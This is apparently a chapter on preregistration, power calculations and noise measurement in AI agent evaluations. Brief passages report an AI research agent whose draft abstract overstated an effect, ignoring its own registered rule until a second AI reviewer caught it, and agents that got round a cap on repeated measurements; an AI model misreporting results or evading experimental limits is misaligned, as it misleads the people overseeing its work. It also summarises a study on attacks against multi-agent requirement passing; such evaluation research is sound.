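| Primary outcome | Success rate of B minus success rate of A, averaged over tasks |
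| Analysis | A 95% confidence interval from resampling whole tasks, using the attached script |
| Verdict | *Adopt B* if the estimate is at least 5 points and the interval lies above zero. *No worthwhile gain* if the whole interval lies below 5 points. *Unresolved* otherwise, in which case the team keeps A |
| Stopping | One run and one analysis, after the last episode. If the provider withdraws the model before the run is complete, the verdict is *unresolved* |
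| Pilot history | 20 variants on 100 development tasks, with all scores attached |
| Exploratory | Cost, token use and results by type of task |

Most of these entries could reasonably have been different. For example, the team might have counted a grader repair in the primary result if it had arranged for someone to check passes and failures equally without knowing which scaffold produced them.

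Before it registers, the team should know that if B's true gain is exactly 5 points, B will fail the verdict rule about half of the time, however many tasks the team uses, because about half of all possible estimates will fall below 5. To be fairly sure of adopting a scaffold with a true gain of 5 points, the team would have to accept estimates below 5, and it would then sometimes adopt a scaffold that gains only 2 or 3.

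### Making the record checkable

A plan kept in a team's private folder proves little to anyone else, because the team could have edited it at any time. Publishing a hash of the plan before the run lets others detect later edits. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length, and changing a single character of the file changes the string. When the team publishes the file after the run, anyone can recompute the hash and check it against the published one. For the autonomous runs, the researchers registered a hash of every file in their system. They later deployed the frozen files again and compared them with the pilot's, which showed that the pilot had used the same files as the counted runs.

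The team has to deposit the hash somewhere outside its control, because a hash doesn't show when it was made. The date on a code repository commit is weak evidence because it comes from the author's own computer. A public registry such as the Open Science Framework adds its own time stamp and can keep the plan hidden until the researchers release it. But a team could deposit five hidden plans with different predictions and reveal only the one whose prediction came true. This is harder if the registry lists every deposit, even without its contents.

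Shin and colleagues hashed the plan for every experiment before they opened the random seeds it would use. They also assigned separate ranges of seeds to design, training and evaluation, so that the model would not be evaluated on games it had trained on. But different seeds sometimes produced the same game. In one set, the scripted player's games on 200 seeds included only 103 distinct games, and 98 of the seeds produced the same one. The researchers therefore counted each distinct game, rather than each seed, as one observation. Agent benchmarks can have the same problem if a sealed task is nearly a copy of a development task, for instance because both come from the same bug in the same repository. A check that compares only task identifiers will miss the near-copy because the identifiers differ.

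They ran every analysis script on positive and negative controls before using it on the results. The team in the running example could do this with little work. For a negative control, it randomly splits the old scaffold's development episodes into two groups and runs the script as though they were A and B, which should usually show no gain. For a positive control, it changes enough failures to passes in one group to create a 15-point gain and checks that the script finds it. A script that subtracts the scores in the wrong order or counts timeouts as missing data will probably fail one of these checks, and the team can then fix it before knowing whether the fix favours A or B.

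Somebody also has to compare the final report with the plan. In one of the autonomous runs, the AI research agent wrote a rule, before seeing its results, for when it would have to qualify its main claim. Its planned controls then produced changes as large as the effect, but the abstract of its draft presented the effect without applying the rule. A second AI model noticed the omission when it reviewed the draft with access to all the records, which a reader with only the draft could not have done. In the final version, the agent reported that it had not established the effect.

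### Staged plans and amendments

Some decisions depend on facts that the team does not have yet. Vaccaro's template handles these with staged registration, in which researchers register the initial design together with rules for what follows. In Vaccaro's example, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder items from a backup set if it is above 90%. The pilot's results determine which registered rule applies, and the researchers can't add a new rule just because they dislike the result. An eligibility gate works the same way, and both work only if someone anticipated the problem.

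When a registration doesn't say what to do about a problem, the team needs to amend it. *Explore or Confirm?*, for example, had a cap on repeated measurements, which the researchers withdrew after agents got round it in trial runs. Such behaviour would be hard to plan for in advance, and keeping the cap just to follow the original registration would have spoiled the experiment. Because the researchers withdrew the cap before collecting the data affected by the change, the main run could still test the amended plan. The trial runs became development runs, since their results had changed the design.

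An amendment should give its date, the reason for the change and, most importantly, the results that the researchers had already seen. The amendment to the plan for the autonomous runs counted the pilot among the five and cancelled the final scheduled run, so a run with a known result replaced one that had not yet taken place. The pilot also differed from the other runs in that its workspace contained no earlier runs. All five runs produced a finished paper, so the change probably did not alter the main finding.

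Carro and colleagues suggest keeping the whole plan under version control so that every revision remains visible. This suits a team that works in short cycles, with one quick pass through the planning phases, a registration, outside comments and then the full evaluation. Frequent revisions can make the registration harder to follow, so the final report should identify which version was in force when the sealed tasks were opened.

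### Objections to preregistration

Horton and colleagues doubted that registration is worth the trouble for very cheap experiments. A stronger objection is that a researcher can run a cheap study, register it an hour later and run it again, so registration binds only people who were already honest. But expense discourages researchers from trying every variation, and cheap experiments lack that restraint. Vaccaro therefore argues that they need registration most, and also points to meta-analyses, which combine published results. These cost almost nothing to run, yet registering them in advance is now widely supported in medicine.

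Vaccaro's argument is stronger than Horton and colleagues' objection, whose premise is doubtful for agents anyway. The autonomous research runs each took between 6.5 and 11.7 hours of active work to reach a first draft. Unseen tasks are even harder to obtain. Nguyen's project had no suitable set left after three attempts, and cheap computing could not have made the used tasks unseen again. Horton and colleagues' objection fits short questionnaires for language models, where a researcher can write new questions in an afternoon.

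A researcher can still cheat by secretly running the test before registering it. Exploring hundreds of settings and registering only the one that worked, as the team in the running example does, is harmless if the confirmatory data are really new. To deter cheating, Vaccaro relies on researchers disclosing their pilots and signing a statement that data collection has not begun, and concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie about both, though with more to lose if caught. Carro and colleagues add outside review, because a reviewer who demands even a small change to the plan makes results collected in secret unusable. A stronger safeguard for agents would be to have an independent party hold the sealed tasks, so that the team could not run them early. None of these safeguards works against a developer who controls the tasks, the model and the logs.

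Another objection is that any single registered design is arbitrary. It combines one prompt, one model and one token limit out of thousands of possible combinations, and registering it does not make it representative. Vaccaro accepts this and suggests registering a range of designs, with a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. Whether a team needs a range depends on its question. The team in the running example wants to know about the scaffold and model that it intends to use, so one design is enough. A researcher who claims that language models in general show anchoring needs a range, and the cost rises with every model and prompt added. For long agent tasks, the budget may cover only a few models and two or three prompts, which is still weak support for a general claim.

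Open code and registration solve different problems. Many machine-learning researchers would say that their field already has a better safeguard in open code, because anyone can rerun a published experiment, which is seldom possible with human subjects, and a rerun is harder to dispute than a promise. But a rerun only shows that the published settings give the published result. If the team in the running example released its best variant and the 100 development tasks, other people would find much the same inflated score and learn nothing about the other 19 variants. A sceptic could try different settings or write new tasks, but Vaccaro argues that reviewers have deadlines and computing bills, and that only the original researchers already know what was tried. The template requires researchers to say whether they will share code and raw outputs.

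Preregistration can help researchers who want to estimate the size of an effect or predict performance on new tasks, even if they run no significance test. They can register the quantity they will estimate, the interval they will report, or the measure of prediction error and the data on which they will compute it. This is useful because researchers can tune an estimate by choosing prompts and exclusions just as easily as they can tune a p-value. Some statisticians dislike preregistration because they associate it with significance tests, which reduce a result to a yes or no at an arbitrary threshold. Their objection has some force against verdict rules, including the one in the sample registration, where estimates of 4.9 and 5.1 points lead to different decisions. A team that has to adopt one scaffold or the other needs a threshold, but it should also publish the estimate and the interval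 so that people with other needs can set their own.

Vaccaro also considers the worry that compulsory registration would discourage unplanned discoveries, since researchers have found much of what they know about language models by accident. Researchers can still report a finding as accidental and then test it in a registered follow-up. A more serious objection is that registration takes time and attention, so a small group that has to write a full plan for every idea will try fewer ideas. This is a reason to register confirmatory evaluations but not development runs.

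### Evidence from registered reports

The best evidence that registration changes results comes from psychology, partly from research on registered reports. For these, a journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data and agrees to publish the study whatever the results, provided they follow the plan. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared such reports with the standard psychology literature in *An excess of positive results* (2021). Vaccaro cites this and two other comparisons as early evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies.

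Registration would produce this pattern if it prevented researchers from searching for significant results, but these comparisons are observational. Researchers chose which studies to register, and they may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt or for replications of findings that others doubt. Such studies would produce more null results under any rules. Registered reports also come with a promise of publication, which keeps null results from going unpublished. The published record would therefore contain more of them even if no researcher had ever adjusted an analysis. Reviewers may also improve the design before the study begins, for example by asking for a larger sample.

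An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning projects to register or not, then repeating all of them on fresh data. This would show whether registered results hold up better, which a count of positive results can't show. A lower rate of positive results is an improvement only if the missing ones were false, and the rate would also fall if a field tested worse ideas or ran studies too small to detect real effects. AI evaluations would suit such an experiment better than psychology does, because repeating them requires no human subjects.

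## Power calculations: the smallest effect a planned evaluation could detect

The sample registration doesn't specify how many sealed tasks the team will use or how many times each scaffold will attempt each task. The team sets both numbers with a power calculation, which relates the size of an evaluation to the smallest true gain it would probably detect. The calculation takes a few minutes and can show that an evaluation of several thousand episodes has little chance of answering its question.

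### The minimum detectable effect

Suppose the team runs scaffolds A and B on the same tasks and averages the difference in success. The standard error measures how much this average would vary across samples of similar tasks. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the difference is statistically significant when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gain were 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall below that threshold half of the time. For the estimate to exceed the threshold 80% of the time, the true gain must be 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its mean only 20% of the time. The minimum detectable effect (MDE) at 80% power is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. At 90% power, it is 3.24 standard errors.

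The standard error depends on four quantities:

- n, the number of tasks;
- m, the number of runs per agent on each task;
- t, the variance between tasks in the true difference between the agents;
- s, the run-to-run variance of the difference when each agent attempts a task once.

Averaging over m runs divides s by m but leaves t unchanged, so the variance per task is t + s/m, and

MDE = 2.8 × √((t + s/m) / n).

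Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this formula from the literature on experimental design to language models, along with much of the related advice on pairing and clustering. In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions, and the MDE falls from 13.2 to 7.5 points when each model answers every question ten times instead of once. (Miller sets t at 1/9. The paper's stated assumptions actually give 1/12, which would make the figures about 12.9 and 6.8.)

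In the running example, let t be 0.05 and s be 0.15. When t is 0.05, the true difference between the scaffolds has a standard deviation of 22 points across tasks, so B may be much better on some tasks and much worse on others even if its average gain is small. s would be 0.15 if, for example, each scaffold always gave the same result on 70% of tasks and had an even chance of success on the rest.

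| Tasks | Runs per scaffold on each task | Total episodes | MDE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 400 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 5 | 2,000 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 11 | 4,400 | 5.0 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.4 |
| 500 | 2 | 2,000 | 4.4 |
| 628 | 1 | 1,256 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 4.0 |

With 200 tasks and one run each, the team would usually miss a gain of 5 points. Five runs per task lower the minimum detectable effect to 5.6 points, but more runs can't lower it below 4.4 because they don't reduce the variation between tasks.

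The MDE is for a test against zero, but the sample registration also requires an estimated gain of at least 5 points before the team adopts B. With 200 tasks and five runs, the standard error is 2 points, so B's true gain would have to be about 6.7 points for an 80% chance of adoption.

Pairing already lowers the MDE. A hard task lowers both scaffolds' scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference between them. If the team gave each scaffold its own 200 tasks and both succeeded about 30% of the time, the MDE with single runs would be about 13 points instead of 8.9.

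### More tasks or more runs

Three rows of the table use 2,000 episodes, and the MDE falls as the team spreads them over more tasks. If each scaffold has a fixed number of episodes, N = nm, the variance of the average difference is (tm + s)/N, which is smallest when m is 1, whatever the values of t and s. A team with unlimited tasks therefore gets the lowest MDE by running each task once.

The number of tasks is usually limited because someone has to write and validate them. Suppose preparing a task costs c times as much as running both scaffolds on it once. The cheapest design for a given MDE then uses about √(c × s/t) runs per task. In the running example s/t is 3, so if a new task costs as much as 12 pairs of episodes, the cheapest design runs both scaffolds six times on each task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that run-to-run noise usually exceeds the noise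 from the choice of questions in paired comparisons, so repeated runs often help substantially.

Some published calculations give a number of runs but leave out the number of tasks. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. These figures have no floor because they leave out t. They apply to a team comparing agents on one fixed set of tasks, but the team in the running example has to include t because it wants to know about tasks it has not seen.

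Miller advises against trying to reduce s by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, unless the team also intends to use the agent at that temperature. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always gives its likelier answer, so every question becomes a certain success or a certain failure. The variance of a single run stays the same, but all of it now comes from differences between questions, so repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

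### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The formula gives the smallest effect a design could detect, and the team must decide separately which effects are worth detecting. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends targeting the smallest change that would alter the engineering decision. The team in the running example might settle on 5 points because the new scaffold uses more tokens and would take two weeks to install. Neither reason depends on B's results, so the team can weigh both before it has any.

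If a team waits until it has seen the results to choose the smallest gain worth having, the results will influence the choice. After seeing a gain of 3.2 points, a team that likes scaffold B can easily persuade itself that 3 points was always worth having. A team can also set the threshold beforehand to suit its budget, by declaring that only gains of at least 9 points matter because it can afford 200 episodes per scaffold. The calculation will then show that 200 episodes are enough, but the evaluation will probably miss a gain of 6 points, which the team would still have wanted.

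B's lead in development is a particularly bad basis for the calculation. In the earlier example of selecting among 20 variants, the winner led the average variant by 8.6 points, and half of that lead was luck. A team that planned for 8.6 points would conclude that running 200 tasks once each was nearly enough. That evaluation would have about 27% power to detect the real gain of 4.3 points.

Setting the smallest effect of interest in advance also prevents a team from treating every significant result as important. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested for biases in models' judgments and whether they change when a model gives five weighted estimates instead of one. Jhang set the smallest effects of interest before the main study, at 5 percentage points for most measures. Eleven of the 45 registered tests confirmed an effect in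 the stated direction or, for two-sided tests, in either direction. The confidence limit lay beyond the smallest effect of interest in only one of the eleven, and in the other ten even the estimate was below it.

Some researchers calculate power after the run, using the effect they observed. This adds nothing to the p-value, because the same ratio of estimate to standard error determines both. A p-value of 0.05 means the estimate was 1.96 standard errors from zero, and if that were the true effect, half of all repetitions would fail to reach significance. The "observed power" is then 50%, whether the study had 50 tasks or 5,000. A p-value of 0.20 corresponds to about 25%, and one of 0.01 to about 73%. As Jarmak points out, it is therefore circular to explain a null result by its low observed power. A confidence interval is more useful, because it shows which effects the data have not ruled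 out.

### Finding the variances

The team needs values for t and s before it has any confirmatory data, so it must estimate them from development runs. It can run A and B three times each on the 100 development tasks. The variance between repeats of the same task gives s. The team then averages the difference between A and B over the three repeats of each task. The variance of these averages across tasks gives t + s/3, and subtracting s/3 leaves t. A team that skips the subtraction counts some run-to-run noise as variation between tasks, and so underestimates how much further runs per task could lower the smallest detectable effect.

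These estimates are uncertain, and the sealed tasks may vary more than the development tasks. Jarmak recommends adding a margin, and cites advice from reinforcement learning to estimate the variance from at least 20 pilot runs. If t and s were both 50% larger than the team estimated, the MDE with 200 tasks and five runs would be 6.9 points instead of 5.6.

*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) planned its evaluation carefully but underestimated the noise. The study examined memory in models that control robots, and compared how often outcomes changed after a real intervention and after a sham one. Its researchers froze a power simulation that assumed a 5% rate of change under the sham, and used it to choose a margin of 7.5 percentage points for declaring the two rates equivalent. The actual rate under the sham was between 12% and 14.5%, so the variance of the sham results was more than double what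 they had assumed. They later repeated the simulation with realistic values and labelled it a diagnostic that did not replace the original. Unlike observed power, this was informative, because they updated the noise but kept the effect they had planned to detect.

A team with tasks in reserve can correct such an error during the run. *StatClaim* (2026), which describes a system for writing study designs as programs, includes blinded sample-size re-estimation. Partway through the run, the team estimates the variance from the pooled results, without separating the two groups, and updates the planned sample size. Because nobody has seen which group is ahead, the team cannot extend the run in response to an unfavourable result. The registration still has to include the procedure from the start.

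### Related tasks and several hypotheses

The formula assumes that tasks are independent. Suppose the 200 tasks come from 20 code repositories, ten from each. If B has a tool that suits one repository, it will probably gain on several of that repository's tasks, so those ten tasks carry less information than ten unrelated ones. For groups of k tasks whose differences correlate at ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the variance here and raises the MDE from 5.6 to 7.7 points.

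Miller measured the problem on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error. That figure is for one model's score, and a paired comparison may remove part of the shared variation. The remedy is to base the calculation on whole groups and to sample from many of them. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) re-analysed existing benchmark records and found that three quarters of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite were enough to meet the target for resolved comparisons if the sample included at least one task from every repository. Setting each repository's minimum in proportion to its size missed the target.

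Testing several hypotheses also raises the MDE, because each test needs a stricter significance level. Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of hypotheses, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a result is not significant. With three hypotheses, the strictest level is 0.0167, and the multiplier in the MDE formula rises from 2.8 to 3.24. The team in the running example would need a third more tasks to keep the same MDE, which is a good reason to name a single primary outcome. Published rankings seldom correct for multiple tests. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, re-analysed a public comparison of many models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction.

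*Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a registered study of systems in which one agent passes a user's requirements to others. It tested whether sending the requirements as a cryptographically signed list, rather than an ordinary structured message, leads to fewer decisions that break a requirement. The main test had 144 pairs of episodes and a significance level of 0.0167. Chen, Zhu and colleagues assumed that the two methods would have different outcomes in 20% to 25% of pairs (the discordance), and expected 80% power to detect a difference of about 12 percentage points.

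With one pass-or-fail result per method, the variance per pair is the discordance minus the square of the difference, and the square is small enough to ignore here. The formula gives 3.24 × √(0.20/144), or 12.1 points, at the lower discordance and 13.5 points at the higher. The published statement therefore matches the result for the lower discordance, the optimistic end of the assumed range.

It also treats the pairs as independent, although they came from 48 tasks, each run under three kinds of attack. If results for the same task correlated at 0.3, the MDE would be about 15 points, and if they were identical it would be about 21. This did not change the verdict. Signed lists reduced unsafe decisions from 69.4% to 9.0%, a drop of 60.4 points, and the researchers computed the confidence interval for that drop by resampling whole tasks.

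### Showing that a difference is small

To claim that two agents perform equally well, a team has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference between the agents lies inside it. A difference that is not statistically significant is not enough. A non-inferiority test checks whether a new agent is worse by less than the margin, which suits a cheaper scaffold that only needs to be about as good as the old one. An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions, usually by seeing whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits.

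The verdict *no worthwhile gain* in the sample registration works like a non-inferiority test, because it requires the whole 95% interval to lie below 5 points. If B's true gain over A is zero, 200 tasks with five runs each would lead to this verdict about 71% of the time, and 200 tasks with single runs only 35%. Reaching 80% requires a standard error of at most 5/2.8 points. An MDE of 5 points requires the same, so a team with 80% power to detect a 5-point gain also has 80% power to rule one out when the true gain is zero.

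Equivalence is slightly harder to show. For 80% power when the true difference is zero, the margin must be at least 2.93 standard errors. With 200 tasks each run once, the 90% interval would extend about 5.2 points on either side of the estimate, so it could not fit inside a 5-point margin even if the estimate were zero.

Chen and colleagues wanted to show that signing a list of requirements does not reduce the share of correct decisions when nobody is attacking, with an equivalence margin of 5 points. They stated beforehand that the test was weakly powered. With 48 pairs, the estimated difference was 4.2 points and the 90% interval ran from −4.2 to 12.5. That interval was too wide to fit within the margin, wherever it was centred. They repeated the comparison with a second model and 36 pairs, and the estimated difference was exactly zero. They still correctly concluded "not shown equivalent",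 because the 95% interval ran from −8.3 to 8.3 points.

### Safety tests and zero events

Low statistical power is most dangerous when a null result counts as good news. Suppose a new scaffold raises the share of episodes with a destructive action, such as deleting a user's files, from 2% to 6%. With 100 independent episodes for each scaffold, an ordinary significance test would miss the increase about 70% of the time. If the team treats "no significant increase" as permission to deploy, running fewer episodes makes deployment more likely.

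A non-inferiority test reverses the incentive because the team must show that any increase is below a margin, so an evaluation that is too small fails instead of passing. The test also requires far more data. To have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 2 points when both true rates are 2%, the team would need about 770 episodes per scaffold.

Often the agent does nothing harmful during the whole test. The ordinary formula for a standard error then gives zero, which would wrongly imply certainty, but a simple calculation gives an upper bound. If the true rate of harmful episodes is p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

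n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

A team needs 59 clean episodes, meaning episodes without harm, to rule out a harm rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. Ruling out 1% takes 299 clean episodes, and 0.1% takes 2,995. With n clean episodes, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n, so 200 clean episodes can only rule out rates above about 1.5%. If one episode is harmful, the team needs 93 episodes in total to rule out 5%.

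An agent can fail this test even if its rate of harm is well below the limit. An agent that causes harm in 2% of episodes has only a 30% chance of completing 59 episodes without harm. To have an 80% chance of passing, an agent needs a true rate below 0.4%. A team that expects a rate near 2% should plan a longer test that allows a few harmful episodes, and preregister how many it will allow.

The bound also assumes independent episodes drawn from the situations that matter. Fifty-nine clean attempts at one task provide little evidence about others. Chen and colleagues found no unsafe decisions in 48 episodes in which an attacker altered the signed list. That count alone would not rule out a rate of about 6%, but their software rejects any list whose signature does not match, which is a better argument.

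### Exaggeration in weak tests

A significant result from a weak test is also misleading, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. Suppose the team runs 200 tasks once, and B's true gain is 3 points. The standard error is 3.2 points, so an estimate has to exceed 6.2 points to be significant. The team will get a significant gain about 16% of the time, and those estimates will all be at least twice the true gain, with an average of 7.9 points.

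If the true gain were only 1 point, nearly one in five significant results would favour the wrong scaffold. At 80% power, the average exaggeration in significant results falls to about an eighth of the true gain.

The same distortion arises when a team keeps a change only if it looks like an improvement, and preregistration does not prevent it. A significant result from a registered evaluation with 16% power still overstates the effect, although registration helps readers find the evaluations that did not reach significance.

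Jarmak describes a comparison of two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, in which one led by 5.4 points overall and by 30 points on a single task. After three fresh runs of each configuration, the overall lead fell to 0.35 points and the lead on that task fell to zero. With only five tasks, an estimate must lie 2.78 standard errors from zero to be significant, rather than 1.96, so the MDE formula's multiplier of 2.8 would be far too low.

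### Power by simulation

The formula covers one average difference and one test against zero. Many registered analyses are more complicated, with grouped tasks, corrections for testing several hypotheses, rules for missing answers, or verdicts with more than one condition. For these, researchers can estimate power by simulation. They specify how the data arise, including the sizes of the effect and the noise, then generate thousands of artificial studies and apply the registered analysis to each. The estimated power is the share of these studies that reach the verdict.

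A power estimate from simulation has its own random error. When power is near 80%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 simulated studies and about 0.8 with 10,000. *StatClaim* therefore accepts a design only if the lower end of the interval for its power reaches the required minimum, and otherwise leaves the question undecided. Simulating more studies cannot correct a wrong assumption about the data, as the robot study found.

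Jhang used simulation to decide which hypotheses to test formally for each model. The program shifted the average effect in the development data to a chosen size, resampled as many items as the main study would have, and ran the whole analysis, including Holm's correction. It did this 1,000 times each for true effects of zero, the smallest effect of interest and twice that size. Jhang also repeated the simulations with standard deviations 1.5 times and twice as large as in development, in case the development run had understated the variability.

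The main study handled missing answers in two ways. One analysis used only items with complete answers. The other, protective analysis replaced each missing answer with either 0% or 100%, whichever was less favourable to the hypothesis. For most measures, a hypothesis had to pass the protective analysis to count as confirmed, but Jhang's frozen screening rule was based only on the simulated power of the complete-answer analysis.

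One hypothesis was that Claude Sonnet 5.5 shows hindsight bias, meaning that after being told how a situation turned out and instructed to ignore it, the model would still rate that outcome as more likely than it had before. If the true shift were 5 points, the simulated chance of confirmation was 1.000 with complete items and 0.003 with the protective analysis, which would decide the verdict. Jhang kept the hypothesis under the rule, and so registered a test that had almost no chance of confirming a shift of that size.

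The figure of 0.003 was probably too pessimistic, because the simulation assumed that at least 2% of answers would be missing, while this model had lost none of its 618 answers in development. It lost none in the main study either, so the protective analysis had no missing answers to replace. The hypothesis failed because the shift went in the opposite direction from the prediction, averaging −3.2 points (95% interval −4.8 to −1.6).

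The protective analysis did change the verdict for another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash at its low reasoning setting. On the 89 items with complete answers, the model showed a significant difference of 1.6 points between the two answer formats. The ninetieth item was missing one answer, and replacing it with the least favourable value reduced the difference to 1.1 points, which was not significant. A screening rule that used the protective analysis would have shown in advance that one missing answer could change the verdict. Jhang could then have registered a less extreme replacement for missing answers or planned for more items.

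## Measurements of noise in agent benchmarks

A power calculation needs values for the run-to-run variance s and the between-task variance t, and a team with only a few development runs can't estimate either one well. The team can compare its estimates with published measurements. These measurements also show that a team can measure the wrong kind of noise very precisely, because repeating an agent, repeating a task and repeating a whole method of building agents each measure a different kind.

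### The same agent, run again

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* tested three language models, each in two scaffolds and at two temperature settings. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 episodes. Although nothing changed between the ten runs of a combination, its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One combination's scores ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. A team that ran it once before changing the scaffold and once after could have measured a gain of 5 points even if the change had no effect.

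At temperature 0, the standard deviation of the scores stayed the same for two of the six pairs of model and scaffold and rose for the other four, although every run should in theory be identical. The software that runs a model rounds its arithmetic slightly differently depending on how it splits and batches the work, and one changed token (a word or part of one) can change the outcome. In two runs on the same bug, a model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Temperature 0 also cut one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a team that used it to remove noise would have changed the performance it was trying to measure.

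The standard deviation of a single-run score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. The 1-point figure falls to eight runs at the lowest standard deviation and rises to 51 at the highest. These standard deviations are rough estimates, however, because each comes from only ten runs. If the true value were 1.4 points for every combination, the estimates would usually fall between 0.8 and 2.0, which covers nearly the whole observed range. A team should therefore not plan on a standard deviation of 0.7 because one agent achieved it.

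The standard deviation of a score also depends on the number of tasks, so a team can carry s over to another benchmark but not the standard deviation. If two agents each have a standard deviation of σ on n tasks, and their runs are independent, s is 2nσ². Nguyen, who tried three times to improve a small coding agent without confirming an improvement, reports two more values. One comes from repeated runs of that agent on 128 tasks. The other comes from the competition the project was preparing for, where entrants had submitted a larger agent several times without changing its files and received different scores on 58 tasks.

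| Measurement | Tasks | Standard deviation of one score (points) | s for two such agents | Tasks needed to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, lowest | 500 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 310 |
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, median | 500 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 860 |
| *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, highest | 500 | 1.8 | 0.32 | 1,170 |
| Nguyen, small agent | 128 | 2.0 | 0.11 | 490 |
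| Nguyen, competition scores | 58 | 2.7 | 0.08 | 420 |

*The last column assumes one run per agent on each task, 80% power and t = 0.05.*

The earlier power example assumed that s was 0.15, which lies within this range, but the number of tasks needed varies almost fourfold across the range. For the competition, Nguyen calculates that each of two versions would need about ten submissions to detect a gain of two tasks in 58. The competition allows one submission per day, so the comparison would take about twenty days.

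The three models in the SWE-bench study are much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The score of an agent that solves nearly every task can vary less between runs, and at a success rate of 95% the standard deviation on 500 tasks can't exceed about 1 point. But the study's two scaffolds never condensed a long conversation, whereas many commercial agents do, and the researchers expect longer tasks to amplify small early differences. The study didn't measure either effect, so a team with a strong agent and long tasks has to measure its own noise.

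### Tasks that always come out the same

Most of the noise comes from a minority of tasks. In a preregistered experiment, Nguyen tested whether differences between the project's own prompts and the competition's affected the small agent. The agent attempted each of 231 tasks four times with the competition's prompts and four times with each of four altered versions, for a total of 4,620 runs. It failed 135 tasks in all 20 runs and solved 13 in all 20. All differences between the versions therefore came from the other 83 tasks. None of the altered versions differed significantly from the original, and the largest estimated change was a loss of 2.1 points.

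A gain of 5 points on 231 tasks amounts to about 12 more solved tasks. If the whole gain has to come from those 83 tasks, the success rate on them must rise by about 14 points. A smallest effect of interest that sounds modest for the whole benchmark can therefore be demanding for the tasks where the agent has any chance of changing its result. The variances in the power formula are averages over all tasks, including the ones that never change, so a team should estimate them on tasks with the same mix of difficulty as the sealed set. (It may also decide to exclude tasks without headroom, under a rule set in advance.)

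Tasks that an agent has no real chance of solving also make its score look stable. In two sessions on the 128 tasks, the unchanged small agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs and then in 97 of 512. The standard deviation of such a score would have been 1.75 percentage points if every run had had the same chance of success. It was actually about 1.0, largely because the agent kept failing the same 83 tasks.

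An agent may be able to solve a task that it has failed in every run. An agent that solves a task one time in 20 has a 36% chance of failing it in all 20 runs. Of the 128 tasks, the original agent never solved 83. Two modified agents solved seven of these, but in only 10 of 664 runs. Nguyen points out that tasks with a small chance of success would produce such results without any change to the agent, and does not attribute the results to the modifications.

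The share of uncertain tasks depends on how well the benchmark matches the agent. For *AgentLens* (2026), a method of reviewing coding agents' work, researchers chose a mid-range model because they expected it to be inconsistent, and ran it five times on each of 32 test cases. It passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time and varied on the other 16. Half the cases were uncertain, compared with about a third of the tasks in the prompt experiment. Changes in whether the agent finished a case correctly accounted for 60% of the variance in its overall quality score, far more than inconsistency in the AI judge that graded the rest of the score.

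### The same tasks, or tasks like them

The figures of nine and 36 runs apply only to the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, but most people who read a benchmark score also want to know how the agent would perform on other bugs.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it. The two estimates can be identical, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it accounts for chance in which questions the benchmark's makers chose. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A common shortcut estimates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation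 of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy.

For agents, the smallest detectable difference can be much larger on the wider class of tasks than on the benchmark itself. If t is 0.05, a difference of less than 2.8 points on the wider class cannot be detected with 500 tasks, however often the agents run. With nine runs per agent at the median noise level, the smallest detectable difference is about 3.4 points. Nine runs are thus enough to establish a 2-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, but even 900 are too few to establish that lead for similar bugs.

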